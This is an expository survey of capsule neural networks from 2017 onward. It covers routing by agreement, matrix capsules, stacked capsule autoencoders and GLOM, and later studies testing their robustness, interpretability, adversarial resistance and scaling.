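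They also admitted a serious weakness. A capsule has only one set of pose numbers, so it cannot correctly represent two copies of the same part in its region.

### The 2017 network, step by step

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built a complete classifier that no longer needed the shifts as input. An ordinary convolutional layer first detects local features. The next layer has 1,152 primary capsules, 32 types at each position of a 6 × 6 grid, and each produces a vector of eight numbers. The last layer has one capsule for each of the ten digits, which produces a vector of sixteen numbers. The length of a capsule's vector represents the probability that its object is present, and the direction represents the object's properties.

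Each primary capsule i makes a prediction, or vote, for each digit capsule j by multiplying its own output uᵢ by a trained matrix:

vote: ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

A digit capsule adds up the votes it receives, each weighted by a coupling coefficient cᵢⱼ:

total input: sⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ ûⱼ|ᵢ

A squashing function then brings the length below 1 without changing the direction:

output: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² ÷ (1 + |sⱼ|²)) · (sⱼ ÷ |sⱼ|)

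An input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, and one of length 3 becomes 0.9.

The coupling coefficients determine where each lower capsule sends its output. They come from a softmax over the possible parents, so each capsule's couplings add up to 1. The scores bᵢⱼ in the softmax start at zero, so the couplings are initially equal. Routing by agreement then repeatedly computes the outputs vⱼ, measures the agreement ûⱼ|ᵢ · vⱼ between each vote and each parent's output, and adds that agreement to bᵢⱼ.

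Suppose a mouth capsule and a nose capsule have two possible parents, a face and a house, and each starts with a coupling of 0.50 to both. Their votes for the face are identical vectors of length 0.9. The face's total input also has length 0.9, which squashing reduces to 0.45, so each vote's agreement with the face is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.4. Their votes for the house point in opposite directions and cancel, which leaves an agreement of 0. The mouth's new coupling to the face is

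e^0.4 ÷ (e^0.4 + e^0) = 1.49 ÷ 2.49 ≈ 0.60

and its coupling to the house falls to 0.40. The nose changes in the same way. In the second round the face's output grows to 0.54, which raises the coupling to 0.71. In the third, the last that Sabour and colleagues recommend, the output reaches 0.62.

The mouth capsule still sends 29 percent of its output to the house capsule, so the "tree" in this example is only approximate. The tree in the 2017 network is also shallow, because the network routes only once, from 1,152 capsules for unnamed fragments to ten capsules for digits. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) disputed the claim that deeper versions build a different tree for each image.

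Routing happens afresh for every image, while ordinary training sets the matrices Wᵢⱼ. The training objective is a margin loss, computed separately for each digit k so that an image may contain more than one:

- if digit k is present: max(0, 0.9 − |vₖ|)²
- if it is absent: 0.5 · max(0, |vₖ| − 0.1)²

A correct capsule of length 0.62 therefore adds 0.28², or about 0.08, and a wrong one of length 0.3 adds 0.02. A second objective encourages the vectors to carry detail. The network sets every digit capsule except the correct one to zero, and a small decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from the remaining sixteen numbers. The squared pixel error is multiplied by 0.0005 and added to the loss.

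### What the 2017 experiments found

Sabour and colleagues compared capsule networks with convolutional baselines on MNIST digits and on pairs of overlapping digits. The figures are error rates in percent.

| Network | Routing rounds | Reconstruction | Single digits | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | – | – | 0.39 | 8.1 |
| Capsule | 1 | no | 0.34 | – |
| Capsule | 1 | yes | 0.29 | 7.5 |
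| Capsule | 3 | no | 0.35 | – |
| Capsule | 3 | yes | 0.25 | 5.2 |

The results on single digits are weak evidence for routing. With one round of routing, all the couplings stay equal, so there is no routing by agreement. Without the reconstruction objective, three rounds did no better than one. The best capsule network misclassified only 14 fewer images in 10,000 than the convolutional network, and some of that gap probably comes from the reconstruction objective, which the paper does not report using for the convolutional network.

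The results on overlapping digits are better evidence for capsules. The two digits' bounding boxes overlapped by 80 percent on average, and using three rounds of routing instead of one cut the error from 7.5 to 5.2 percent when both networks were trained with reconstruction. The convolutional baseline had more than twice as many parameters, and Sabour and colleagues had widened it until its accuracy stopped improving. The decoder could also redraw the two digits separately. When they tried to reconstruct a 7 from an image of a 5 and a 0, the decoder did not produce one, which suggests that the digit capsules were not simply fitting whatever ink was available.

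To test robustness to viewpoint, Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on digits placed at random positions on a larger background. They then tested both on affNIST, whose digits also have small rotations, stretches and other affine distortions. They stopped training the capsule network early so that the two had almost the same accuracy on undistorted digits, 99.23 and 99.22 percent. On affNIST the capsule network scored 79 percent and the convolutional network 66 percent. Matching the two beforehand makes this a fairer comparison than most, though the paper doesn't report how much the results varied over repeated runs. The capsule network's error rate still rose from under 1 percent to 21 percent, and Sabour and colleagues call it only "moderately robust" to small distortions. They make a stronger claim in their discussion, where they describe the trained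 matrices as knowledge that "automatically generalizes to novel viewpoints".

The evidence for what the numbers represent is a set of pictures. Sabour and colleagues took the sixteen numbers for a digit, changed one of them in steps of 0.05 from −0.25 to +0.25, and had the decoder redraw the digit after each step. Changing one number made the strokes thicker, changing another altered the skew, and changing a third altered only one part of a 2. They report that one of the sixteen almost always represented width. Other numbers mixed properties, such as scale with thickness or width with translation.

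These pictures show what the decoder does with each number. They don't show that thickening the strokes of a real digit would change the same number and leave the other fifteen alone, which is the kind of check the 2011 paper reported for position. The researchers chose the labels after training, and the paper never calls the network interpretable. The network classifies an image by the length of each digit vector, so even a perfectly readable account of a digit's slant would not explain why the network classified it as a 7.

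Capsule networks had modest results on photographs. An ensemble of seven had an error rate of 10.6 percent on CIFAR-10, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues blamed the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network does better when it can account for everything in the image.

### Matrix capsules, 2018

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) argued that squashing in the 2017 design kept the routing from minimising any sensible objective, and that the routing's measure of agreement barely distinguished a good match from a very good one. Their new version gives each capsule a 4 × 4 pose matrix and a separate number for the probability that its object is present.

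Routing becomes a search for clusters of votes, using a standard statistical method called expectation-maximization (EM). Each parent computes the average and spread of the votes assigned to it. The procedure then reassigns every vote, giving a larger share to parents whose clusters it fits well, and repeats. A parent becomes active when describing the votes by its cluster takes less information than listing them individually. According to Hinton and colleagues, all these steps lower a single quantity, the free energy. This makes the routing about as easy to follow as recall in a Hopfield network.

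Their main test was smallNORB, a set of greyscale stereo photographs of toys taken from many angles and under different lighting. The capsule network had an error rate of 1.4 percent, compared with 2.56 percent for the best published result, which is the 45 percent reduction reported in the abstract. The 1.4 percent came from averaging the network's answers over several crops of each image. With a single crop, the error rate was 1.8 percent, a reduction of about 30 percent. The network had 310,000 parameters, while their own convolutional baseline had 4.2 million and an error rate of 5.2 percent.

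Routing clearly mattered here. The error rate was 9.7 percent with one round, 2.2 percent with two and 1.8 percent with three. It rose to 3.9 percent with five, which is odd if additional rounds simply converge on a better interpretation of the image.

For the viewpoint test, Hinton and colleagues trained both networks on images from six of the eighteen directions around each toy. They stopped training the capsule network when its error rate on those directions matched the convolutional network's, at 3.7 percent. On unseen directions, the convolutional network's error rate was 20 percent and the capsule network's was 13.5 percent. In a similar test with unseen camera heights, the rates were 17.8 and 12.3 percent. This is the best evidence for the original idea, because it tests what capsules were designed to do and compares networks that performed equally well on familiar views. But the capsule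 network's error rate still more than tripled on new directions, so its knowledge of shape carried over only partly.

The paper also claims that capsule networks are more robust to adversarial examples. Under the fast gradient sign method and a repeated version of it, the capsule network kept much more of its accuracy than the convolutional one. Hinton and colleagues checked for the fault that Brendel and Bethge had reported in the saturated networks. The capsule network had fewer zero gradients than the convolutional one. Its gradients were about a hundred times smaller, but those of the saturated networks had shrunk far more.

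That rules out one kind of gradient masking but not others. For instance, the gradient may still exist but point in a direction that doesn't help the attacker after several rounds of routing. Another of their results suggests this is a real possibility: when they built the adversarial images on a separate convolutional network, the capsule network did not resist them noticeably better than a second convolutional network did. Its advantage appeared only when the attacker had to compute gradients through the capsules.

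The same three researchers then tried to detect attacks instead of resisting them. In *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018), the decoder redraws the image from the winning capsule. If an attacker has made the network take a 6 for a 1, the redrawn image tends towards a 1 and differs from the input. The detector flags any image whose pixel difference is above the 95th percentile for normal images, so it wrongly flags 5 percent of normal images. Capsules gave the best detection rates, but the method also worked quite well on convolutional networks with a decoder, so it does not require capsules.

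Frosst and colleagues also attacked their own detector with a method that changes the network's answer while lowering the reconstruction error. The attack evaded the detector but changed fewer answers, particularly for the capsule network. Many of the successful images had come to look like the target class, which would make them hardly adversarial, but the paper supports this resemblance with sample pictures rather than human judgements. The authors doubted that comparing pixels would work for more complex photographs, where two similar scenes can differ in most pixels.

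### What others added

Hinton made bolder claims in public than in the papers, but he was also more cautious. At a Toronto conference in November 2017 he called capsules "a much more robust way to detect objects", according to the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*. He also told the audience that the results came from small datasets and that "until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it." The University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017) reported that Sabour told the New York Times the network could "generalize much better" than those in use.

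The press went beyond this. The New York Times article, which Business Standard (2017) reprinted, said Hinton aimed to build a machine that could recognize a coffee cup from any angle after learning it from one. Neither paper tested anything that demanding, and even the narrowest training in the 2018 paper used three camera heights or six directions. Big Think wrote that traditional neural networks "may already be on their way out", and AIwire (2017) published a guess that Google had probably already shown internally that capsules worked. O'Reilly's tutorial *Introducing capsule networks* promised "the hierarchy of parts for free", although the network it described had only one level of routing.

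The claim of transparency also came largely from other people. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) lists "higher interpretability" among the attractions of capsules when introducing the design. Lüth's slides on the matrix version, *Matrix Capsules with EM routing* (2018), from a May 2018 seminar on explainable machine learning, open with a commentator's statement that each capsule comes "pre-loaded with basic training" on its part of the problem. In the papers, training determines what a primary capsule detects, and nobody assigns it a part in advance. Readers who took the statement literally would have thought the network was far easier to inspect than it was.

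### Stacked capsule autoencoders, 2019

*Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) reversed the direction of prediction, so that objects predict their parts, and used neither labels nor repeated routing. The first stage learns a small set of templates, 24 for MNIST, and works out which are present in an image and in what pose. It then redraws the image by moving, turning and stretching the templates. The second stage groups the parts into objects. Each object capsule has a pose relative to the viewer and a matrix for each of its parts, and the product of the two predicts where that part should be. Training rewards accurate redrawing and accurate prediction of the parts.

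In the earlier voting, a capsule that detected an ambiguous part, such as a circle that could be an eye or a wheel, would have to vote for both a face and a car. Hinton explained in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research* (2021) that the parts now interact before they vote, which resolves the ambiguity and leads to fewer incorrect votes.

This version is easier to interpret than the 2017 network because its templates are pictures. On MNIST they look like pen strokes, and the model redraws each digit from them. A small experiment also isolates the benefit of built-in geometry. Given only dots from up to three overlapping shapes, the model had to assign each dot to the right shape. Its error rate was 2.8 percent, compared with 26 percent for the best baseline, which used the same encoder but a decoder without the geometry.

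To test classification, Kosiorek and colleagues grouped images by which object capsules were active and matched the groups to classes. This gave 98.7 percent accuracy on MNIST, 55 percent on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 25 percent on CIFAR-10. In the paper's results table, the system tied with the best on MNIST, was statistically level with the best on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 scored below a plain autoencoder, which reached 31.4 percent. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that the system "bests leading algorithms". Kosiorek and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to fixed templates, which cannot express real objects and backgrounds.

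The model scored 92.2 percent on affNIST, compared with 90.1 percent for an earlier unsupervised capsule network. Much of this score seems to have depended on attention, not on capsules alone. In ablations, using a simpler convolutional encoder for the parts lowered the score to 81.6 percent, and replacing the attention-based encoder for the objects lowered it to 25.3 percent.

### Hinton's own account in 2021

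Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, conceded that capsule models had taken considerable effort to get working on small datasets and had not scaled well to larger ones. He contrasted them with practical ideas such as transformers, "which just want to work". He thought their fundamental weakness was that a designer has to set aside separate capsules for different types of part. If a car headlight and an eye share a capsule, it cannot distinguish part of a car from part of a face, but if they have different capsules, the network cannot reuse what they have in common.

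He also withdrew much of the complaint about pooling, calling the deficiency "only apparent". A convolutional network's many channels at one grid point can together encode a part's position far more finely than the grid spacing, so pooling need not lose it. He also acknowledged that convolutional networks might be learning something like the pose calculations built into capsules.

Hinton's replacement, GLOM, was a proposed design with no working implementation. Every location in the image has a stack of about five vectors, one per level, for instance for the nostril, nose, face and person found there. At each step, a vector becomes a weighted average of four things: a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, its own previous value, and an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby locations. The weights in that last average come from the same softmax formula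 as the modern Hopfield update, with the neighbours in place of stored patterns. Over time, all the locations on one face should settle on nearly the same face vector. Hinton calls such a region an island, and the islands at the different levels make up the parse tree.

Hinton expected this to make transformer-like systems much more interpretable, but he no longer expected single numbers to have simple meanings. A diagonal line may belong to a tilted square or an upright diamond, and a neuron has to respond to combinations of shape and pose to express that uncertainty. The design therefore loses the readability that the 2017 pictures had seemed to offer. Hinton argued that finding the islands would still be "trivial", so a person could see how the system had divided up an image without knowing what the neurons in each vector encode.

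Good islands are difficult to form. Hinton warned that training neighbouring vectors to agree can make them all collapse to the same value, and he proposed ways to prevent this. *Modern GLOM* (2026) still lists collapse among the problems of encoding such hierarchies inside a network, along with the older problem of learning which whole each part belongs to. It proposes encoding the hierarchy outside the network instead.

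## Capsule networks under test, 2018 to 2025

On affNIST, a set of digits with small rotations, stretches and shifts, the 2017 capsule network scored 79 percent, compared with 66 percent for a convolutional baseline. Gu, Tresp and Hu investigated which parts of the design produced the gain in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021). They concluded that the baseline was weak and that routing by agreement, the capsule network's most distinctive feature, lowered its score.

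### Robustness to viewpoint, one component at a time

The convolutional network of 2017 ended in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in the image, so different weights process a stroke when it moves. Image classifiers more often end in global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image, so the position of a stroke hardly matters. Gu and colleagues built a network from only the capsule network's two convolutional layers, global average pooling and an output layer. As in the 2017 test, they stopped training when the network reached about 99.22 percent accuracy on undistorted digits.

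| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on affNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 2017 baseline | 35.4 | 66 |
| Capsule, 2017 design | 13.5 | 79 |
| Capsule, routing removed | 13.5 | 81.81 |
| Capsule, shared matrices, with routing | 7.5 | 89.03 |
| Capsule, shared matrices, routing removed | 7.5 | 93.21 |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 5.3 | 94.11 |

Each primary capsule in the 2017 design has its own matrices for turning its output into votes, while in the shared-matrix versions all primary capsules use the same set. Gu and colleagues point out that voting with shared matrices and no routing amounts to a small convolution followed by global average pooling. The most robust capsule network in the table is therefore close to the plain network that beat it. Gu and colleagues also quote a published score of 93.1 percent for the matrix capsules of 2018, again slightly below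 the plain network's.

They then changed one component at a time, starting from the version with shared matrices and no routing, which scored 93.55 percent by the end of training. Adding routing lowered this to 90.07, and giving each capsule its own matrices lowered it to 80.49. Removing the squashing function lowered it to 80.42, because the network then had to learn to produce vectors of particular lengths. Removing the reconstruction objective made almost no difference.

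Filter size explains part of the original gap. The 2017 capsule network used filters 9 pixels wide, while the baseline network used filters 5 pixels wide. When Gu and colleagues used 5-pixel filters in both, the capsule network scored 70.34 percent and the baseline 66.08 percent, so the lead shrank from 13 points to about 4. That comparison is a little unfair to the capsule network, which was also less accurate on undistorted digits at this filter size. The network with global average pooling scored higher than both at every width tested.

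This result is awkward for the original argument, since Hinton had blamed pooling for the failings of convolutional networks. But affNIST tests only whether a network can identify the digit, and a network can do well by discarding the digit's pose. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a network, with or without capsules, represents pose.

Capsule networks did better on overlapping digits. On this task, removing the routing lowered accuracy from 93.26 to 90.07 percent, and sharing the matrices lowered it to 86.44. Routing also improved accuracy on the training images, so Gu and colleagues attribute its benefit to a greater capacity to fit the data. The network with global average pooling did much worse than the capsule network, because averaging over the image mixes the two digits. Another convolutional network, with wide filters and fully connected layers, reached 97.11 percent, compared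 with 95.18 for the capsule network.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network beat the capsule network on every task. One could fairly argue that the same capsule design worked adequately on both tasks, while the convolutional network had to be chosen for each. This claim is much smaller than the one made in 2017, and it doesn't depend on routing, which helped on one task and hurt on the other.

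### What routing changes

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, had already tested routing separately from the rest of the design. They fed the output of ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer convolutional network, into a capsule layer and compared five routing methods, including those of 2017 and 2018. The controls for each method were uniform routing, which gave every link the same fixed strength, and random routing, which drew each strength afresh from between 0.8 and 1.2.

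On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the 2017 method scored 88.41 percent with three rounds of routing and 86.49 percent with ten. It scored higher with uniform links (90.86 percent) and random links (91.09 percent). A newer method based on attention scored 93.20 percent with uniform links but 42.57 percent after ten rounds of routing. Only one of the five methods did better with routing than with both uniform and random links, and its margin was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

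Routing did not help with unfamiliar positions either. Paik and colleagues trained networks on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested them on digits rotated by any angle. The 2017 design scored 61.68 percent with uniform links and 59.07 percent with three rounds of routing. When trained on centred digits and tested on shifted ones, it scored 99.02 percent with uniform links and 96.36 percent with routing.

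Two further experiments suggest that the networks hardly used the routing they had trained with. Replacing it with uniform or random links at test time did little harm to accuracy and sometimes raised it. Paik and colleagues also compared two ways of reading an answer from a network trained on digits, choosing either the capsule with the largest input before routing or the capsule to which routing gave the strongest links. Both methods were right on 95.75 percent of images and both were wrong on 2.50 percent. Routing mostly strengthened the links to the capsule that already had the largest input.

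They also found that repeated routing makes the links all or nothing. Each round multiplies a coupling by the exponential of its agreement and then rescales the couplings so that they add up to 1:

new cᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ · exp(aᵢⱼ) ÷ Σ cᵢₖ · exp(aᵢₖ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the agreement between capsule i's vote and parent j's output. A parent with slightly more agreement gets a larger share, which pulls its output towards the vote and raises the agreement further. In the earlier example of a mouth and a nose, the coupling to the face was 0.50, 0.60 and 0.71 in the first three rounds, and it would be above 0.99 by the tenth. A parse tree does need each part to belong to one whole, but Paik and colleagues object that the procedure forces a single assignment even when the evidence is unclear.

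Their evidence has two limits. First, the capsules received images that a 34-layer network had already processed, so routing may have had little left to do. They report that replacing this network with a two-layer one, or stacking several capsule layers, brought no improvement, but they give no figures. Second, their accuracy with the 2018 method on smallNORB, the photographs of toys, was only about 91 percent, whereas Hinton and colleagues had reported 98.2 percent for a network built mostly of capsules. Routing had clearly helped that network, and the later experiment is too different to overturn this result.

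### Whether a parse tree forms

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* tested whether capsules build a hierarchy of parts and wholes. It used 121 architectures with up to eight routing layers, 81 trained for affNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10. If the couplings between capsules form a parse tree, they should change from image to image as different parts appear in different wholes.

The paper measures this with a routing-diversity score. For one capsule with n possible parents, it takes each coupling's standard deviation over all the images and divides it by the value for an ideal router, which sends everything to one parent at a time and uses all n equally often. The average over the parents is

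diversity = (1/n) · Σ std(cⱼ) ÷ √((1 − 1/n) / n)

Multiplying by n gives a rough count of the parents in use. A capsule that never changes its couplings scores 0, and an ideal router scores n. A capsule with seven possible parents that switched evenly between two of them would score about 2.9.

The table gives averages over ten trained copies of a network with sixteen capsules in each of its first four layers and ten output capsules. A capsule counts as dead if its vector's length stays close to zero for every image. The score includes only live parent capsules.

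| Capsule layer | Live capsules | Routing score to the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 3.78 |
| Output | 10.0 | – |

In the middle of the network, the routing hardly depended on the image. It varied more in the last step, where the training objective acts directly on the digit capsules. The fourth layer had only about six live capsules, too few for each of the ten digits to have its own. In one larger network, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer were dead.

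In the first layer, by contrast, all sixteen capsules were active for every image, so none represented a part that some digits have and others lack. If a capsule's length means "this part is present", it should also stay the same when the digit moves or turns. The paper checked this and found that the lengths before and after the change became less correlated as the distortion grew, in every layer tested. The tree therefore lacked both reliable parts in its first layer and flexible links higher up.

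The paper attributes the dead capsules to how training adjusts them. A vote is the product of a capsule's output u and a matrix W. The training signal for W is proportional to u, and the signal for u is proportional to W. If both shrink to a hundredth of their usual size, both also learn about a hundred times more slowly, and at zero neither can recover. The digit capsules avoid this because the objective pushes each of them directly to the right length. In the recorded training runs, capsules that had died stayed dead, which fits this explanation.

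The formulas for routing and attention look very similar, but in routing, each lower capsule divides its output among the possible parents, so a parent can receive almost nothing. In attention, each receiving unit has weights that add up to 1, so it always gets a full share of input. According to the paper, this is why attention avoids the problem.

The paper also says that dead capsules explain why networks with uniform links are more accurate. On affNIST, uniform links did better in all 21 of the best architectures it lists, typically by 3 to 6 points. But on CIFAR-10, routing by agreement matched or beat uniform links in all 21 architectures listed, and a few of the deeper networks with uniform links failed to train properly, with accuracies around 13 to 21 percent. The CIFAR-10 results contradict the claim that routing always lowers accuracy, but they don't affect the finding that routing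 is nearly static.

### What the numbers inside a capsule represent

In *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023) repeated the 2017 experiment of changing one of a capsule's sixteen numbers at a time. They measured the range of values the numbers actually take, which for handwritten digits was −0.55 to 0.5, and used that instead of the assumed range of −0.25 to 0.25. Changing a single number over this wider range often altered both the rotation and the thickness of a digit. The number in a given position could also represent different properties for different digits. Two newer designs, including a deeper one published in 2024, behaved similarly.

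The reverse test changes the image, for example by rotating a digit, and checks how many of the sixteen numbers change. Gu and colleagues measured this with a compactness score, which is zero if all the numbers vary equally and highest if only one does. With sixteen numbers and natural logarithms, the maximum is about 2.8. The capsule network scored 0.003 for rotation and 0.046 for vertical shifts, its best result. Without routing, it scored 0.033 and 0.319. Even without routing, the network spread rotation over nearly all of its numbers, so nobody could read a digit's angle from any one of them.

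Gu and colleagues attributed the meaningful changes in the 2017 pictures to squashing and to a decoder that receives only the correct digit's capsule, both of which a convolutional network can also have. When they trained a convolutional network with such a decoder, changing single values also altered the redrawn digits in recognisable ways, although the values had to be changed by much more.

Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, in *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules*, object more fundamentally to using redrawn images as explanations. A decoder learns to turn a capsule's numbers into something like the training images, so it tends to produce a sensible picture whatever activated the capsule. To find out what activates a capsule, they adjusted random pixels until the capsule responded strongly. When the 2017 design was trained on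 small pictures of clothing, scattered, isolated pixels were enough to produce a strong response.

Their own variant, the γ-capsule, gave images that looked more like clothes. The exception was the capsule for sneakers, which responded to almost anything, and they concluded that the network was using it for "none of the above". The decoder's pictures did not show this, so they were plausible but not faithful in the sense used earlier in this report.

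Tawalbeh and Oramas also tested directly whether capsules represent parts and wholes. They made heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to a primary capsule and to the output capsule above it, then measured how much of the first heatmap lay inside the second. If the primary capsule represents a part of what the output capsule represents, most of its heatmap should lie inside the output capsule's. For the 2017 design, the overlap on handwritten digits was 31 percent at the most generous threshold and 12 percent at the middle one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 73 and 33 percent.

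They warn that the measure favours smooth heatmaps and that theirs were sparse, so a low score may partly reflect the method. The figures would also be easier to interpret alongside results for randomly chosen capsules or an ordinary convolutional network. The overlap test does not support the part-whole claim, and the nearly static routing is stronger evidence against it.

Some of the structure was useful for explanation. Tawalbeh and Oramas used the coupling coefficients to identify the most relevant capsules, then kept only ten of them and 35 first-layer filters. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 99.1 to 95.1 percent. The digits 1 and 7, which look alike, shared four of their ten most relevant capsules. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to believe, because removing most of the network raised test accuracy from 84.3 to over 99 percent, an increase that Tawalbeh and Oramas mention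 but do not explain.

Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas, in *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, did a similar study of the 2018 design, using only handwritten digits. They examined three things that a reader might hope to interpret:

- The pose matrix did contain recognisable properties. Changing one entry bent the top of a 7, and changing another opened or closed the top of a 4. These are features of handwriting, not the position or orientation that the word "pose" suggests.
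- The activations of the hidden capsules looked almost the same for every digit, so they could not explain why the network had chosen one.
- The routing coefficients were more informative. Bondarenko and colleagues ranked capsules by how unevenly they divided their output among parents, on the assumption that an indecisive capsule matters less. Masking the lowest-ranked 14, 42 and 58 percent of the inputs to three successive layers reduced accuracy from 97 to 91 percent.

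The remaining capsules score about 0.94 on the sufficiency ratio introduced earlier. However, the study does not compare them with a random selection of the same size, and a network with many redundant capsules might do nearly as well with any such selection. In both studies, the researchers had to rank, mask and redraw before they could interpret the network. These are post hoc methods, and similar ones can be used on convolutional networks.

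### Adversarial images

The 2018 claim that capsules resist adversarial examples better than convolutional networks was soon in doubt. By July 2019, Qin, Frosst, Sabour, Hinton and colleagues had acknowledged in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* that the advantage did not hold for all attacks, citing work published a month earlier by Michels and others.

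Later tests largely contradicted the original claim. Peer and colleagues attacked both designs with projected gradient descent, a standard iterative gradient attack. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the 2017 design kept 55.76 percent accuracy and the 2018 design kept 10.49 percent. With changes of up to 0.3, both fell below 1 percent. Qin and colleagues found that the same kind of attack made the 2017 design misclassify 99 percent of digits.

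Qin and colleagues therefore turned to detection, using the reconstruction check from the earlier *DARCCC* paper. To find out whether capsules were necessary, they compared a capsule network with two convolutional networks that had the same number of parameters. In one, the last hidden layer was divided into one group of units per digit, and the decoder received only the winning group. In the other, the decoder received the whole layer.

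All three networks detected every digit image that fooled them under the projected-gradient attack. The stronger Carlini-Wagner attack fooled each network on every digit when any wrong answer counted as success. The detector missed 19 percent of these images for the capsule network, 28 percent for the grouped convolutional network and 63 percent for the third network. Most of the improvement came from restricting the decoder's input, which does not require capsules, and the capsules added a smaller amount.

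These attacks were not designed to evade the detector. As in the *DARCCC* paper, an attack that also lowered the reconstruction error could evade it but succeeded less often, and many of the resulting images resembled the wrong digit. The capsule network still had the highest detection rate. The detector did worst on photographs of house numbers, where comparing pixels is a poor measure of similarity.

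In 2021 a new attack weakened this defence as well. According to Gu and colleagues, it was the first designed specifically for capsule networks, and it both lowered their accuracy and helped more images past the detector. The attack targets the votes, which a capsule network computes before routing them, so it does not need a gradient that has passed through several rounds of routing. Its success fits the suspicion that routing had obscured useful gradients in earlier attacks.

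The γ-capsules of Peer and colleagues did much better, keeping 92.40 percent accuracy on digits under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. But they trained these networks on attacked images, and it is unclear whether they trained the older capsule designs the same way, so the difference can't be attributed to the new routing method.

They also reported 20.11 percent accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5, and took this as a sign of exceptional robustness because a well-known adversarially trained convolutional network had fallen to zero. But a change that large can turn every image uniform grey, so no network can keep more than about 11 percent accuracy, the share of the most common digit, against the strongest possible attack. Their attack must therefore have missed some adversarial images.

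*RobCaps* (2023) was more favourable to the original idea. It compared capsule and convolutional networks on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and found that capsule networks resisted both adversarial examples and affine distortions better than a convolutional network with a similar number of parameters. Like the critics, it found that routing contributed little. Its findings on distortions differ from those of Gu and colleagues, probably partly because of the choice of convolutional network, which could change the score by almost 30 points in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Gu and colleagues thought that the contest between attacks and defences made it hard to draw a firm conclusion about adversarial robustness, and left it out of their tests.

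### Scale and reproduction

Capsule networks never became competitive on large collections of photographs. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* reports that the best capsule network result on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, was 60.07 percent, from a 2019 design with a different, attention-based form of routing. When the paper appeared in 2023, the best transformer-based and convolutional networks scored 90.88 and 90.02 percent. Nobody had shown the 2017 capsule design working on ImageNet.

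The size of capsule networks is one obstacle to using them on larger images. The 2017 design needs a matrix for each pairing of a primary capsule with a class, and larger images have more positions and so more primary capsules. The routing layer has 1.5 million parameters for handwritten digits and would have about 44 billion for ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

Designers can avoid this by using fewer primary capsules, but adding layers produces dead capsules again. The paper's best CIFAR-10 networks scored between 77 and 79 percent with up to three routing layers, 69 percent with four, 49 percent with five and 43 percent with six. This was a serious handicap, because ordinary networks had become more accurate on photographs largely by growing deeper. Unsuitable hardware may also have held capsule networks back.

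*Limitation of capsule networks* (2019) identified a simpler fault that also makes deep versions hard to train. Most neural networks add a trained constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum, but the 2017 paper does not mention one. Without a bias, a capsule layer produces output vectors of the same lengths for an input and its negative. If every lower capsule's vector changes sign, so do all the votes and outputs. The couplings stay the same because each agreement is the product of a vote and an output, so the two sign changes cancel. The output vectors keep their lengths, which determine the network's answer. The paper proves that every input has such a counterpart, even if the two belong to different classes. Adding a bias removed the fault, raised accuracy and allowed deeper networks to train.

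The 2018 design's results were difficult to reproduce. Bondarenko and colleagues could not match the published performance with an open-source version and noted that others had had the same trouble. Peer and colleagues used an implementation from a 2019 study of the design's pitfalls and reached 83.10 percent on smallNORB, far below the published 98.2. They had shrunk the images and left out the usual random variations during training, so this was not an exact replication. These studies therefore did not confirm the published figure, but they did not refute it either. Peer and colleagues also cite the 2019 study for a fault in the routing, which can make a higher capsule fully active regardless of whether the capsules below it agree, even though their agreement was supposed to be the evidence that an object was there.

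### Did the idea fail, or one version of it?

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* concludes only that the 2017 network does not put the capsule idea into practice, a narrower claim than its title suggests. It leaves open whether another design could. The results described so far are consistent with that possibility. If these networks form no parse tree, experiments on them provide little evidence about how useful one would be. Two earlier models also showed that explicit geometry can work on a small scale: the 2011 network whose position values followed a known shift, and the stacked autoencoder that sorted dots into shapes far better than a similar model without the geometry.

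A capsule has no formal definition, as the paper points out. Defenders can therefore dismiss any failed network as an improper implementation, and it is hard to decide which later designs should count as capsule networks. Peer and colleagues tried to fix this with a definition that includes two measurable conditions. Each capsule must respond to a feature that survives adversarial changes, and each active capsule must favour a single parent. They scored the second condition from 0, for evenly divided couplings, to 1, for a perfect tree. The 2017 routing scored about 0.02, the 2018 routing about 0.3 and their own about 0.48.

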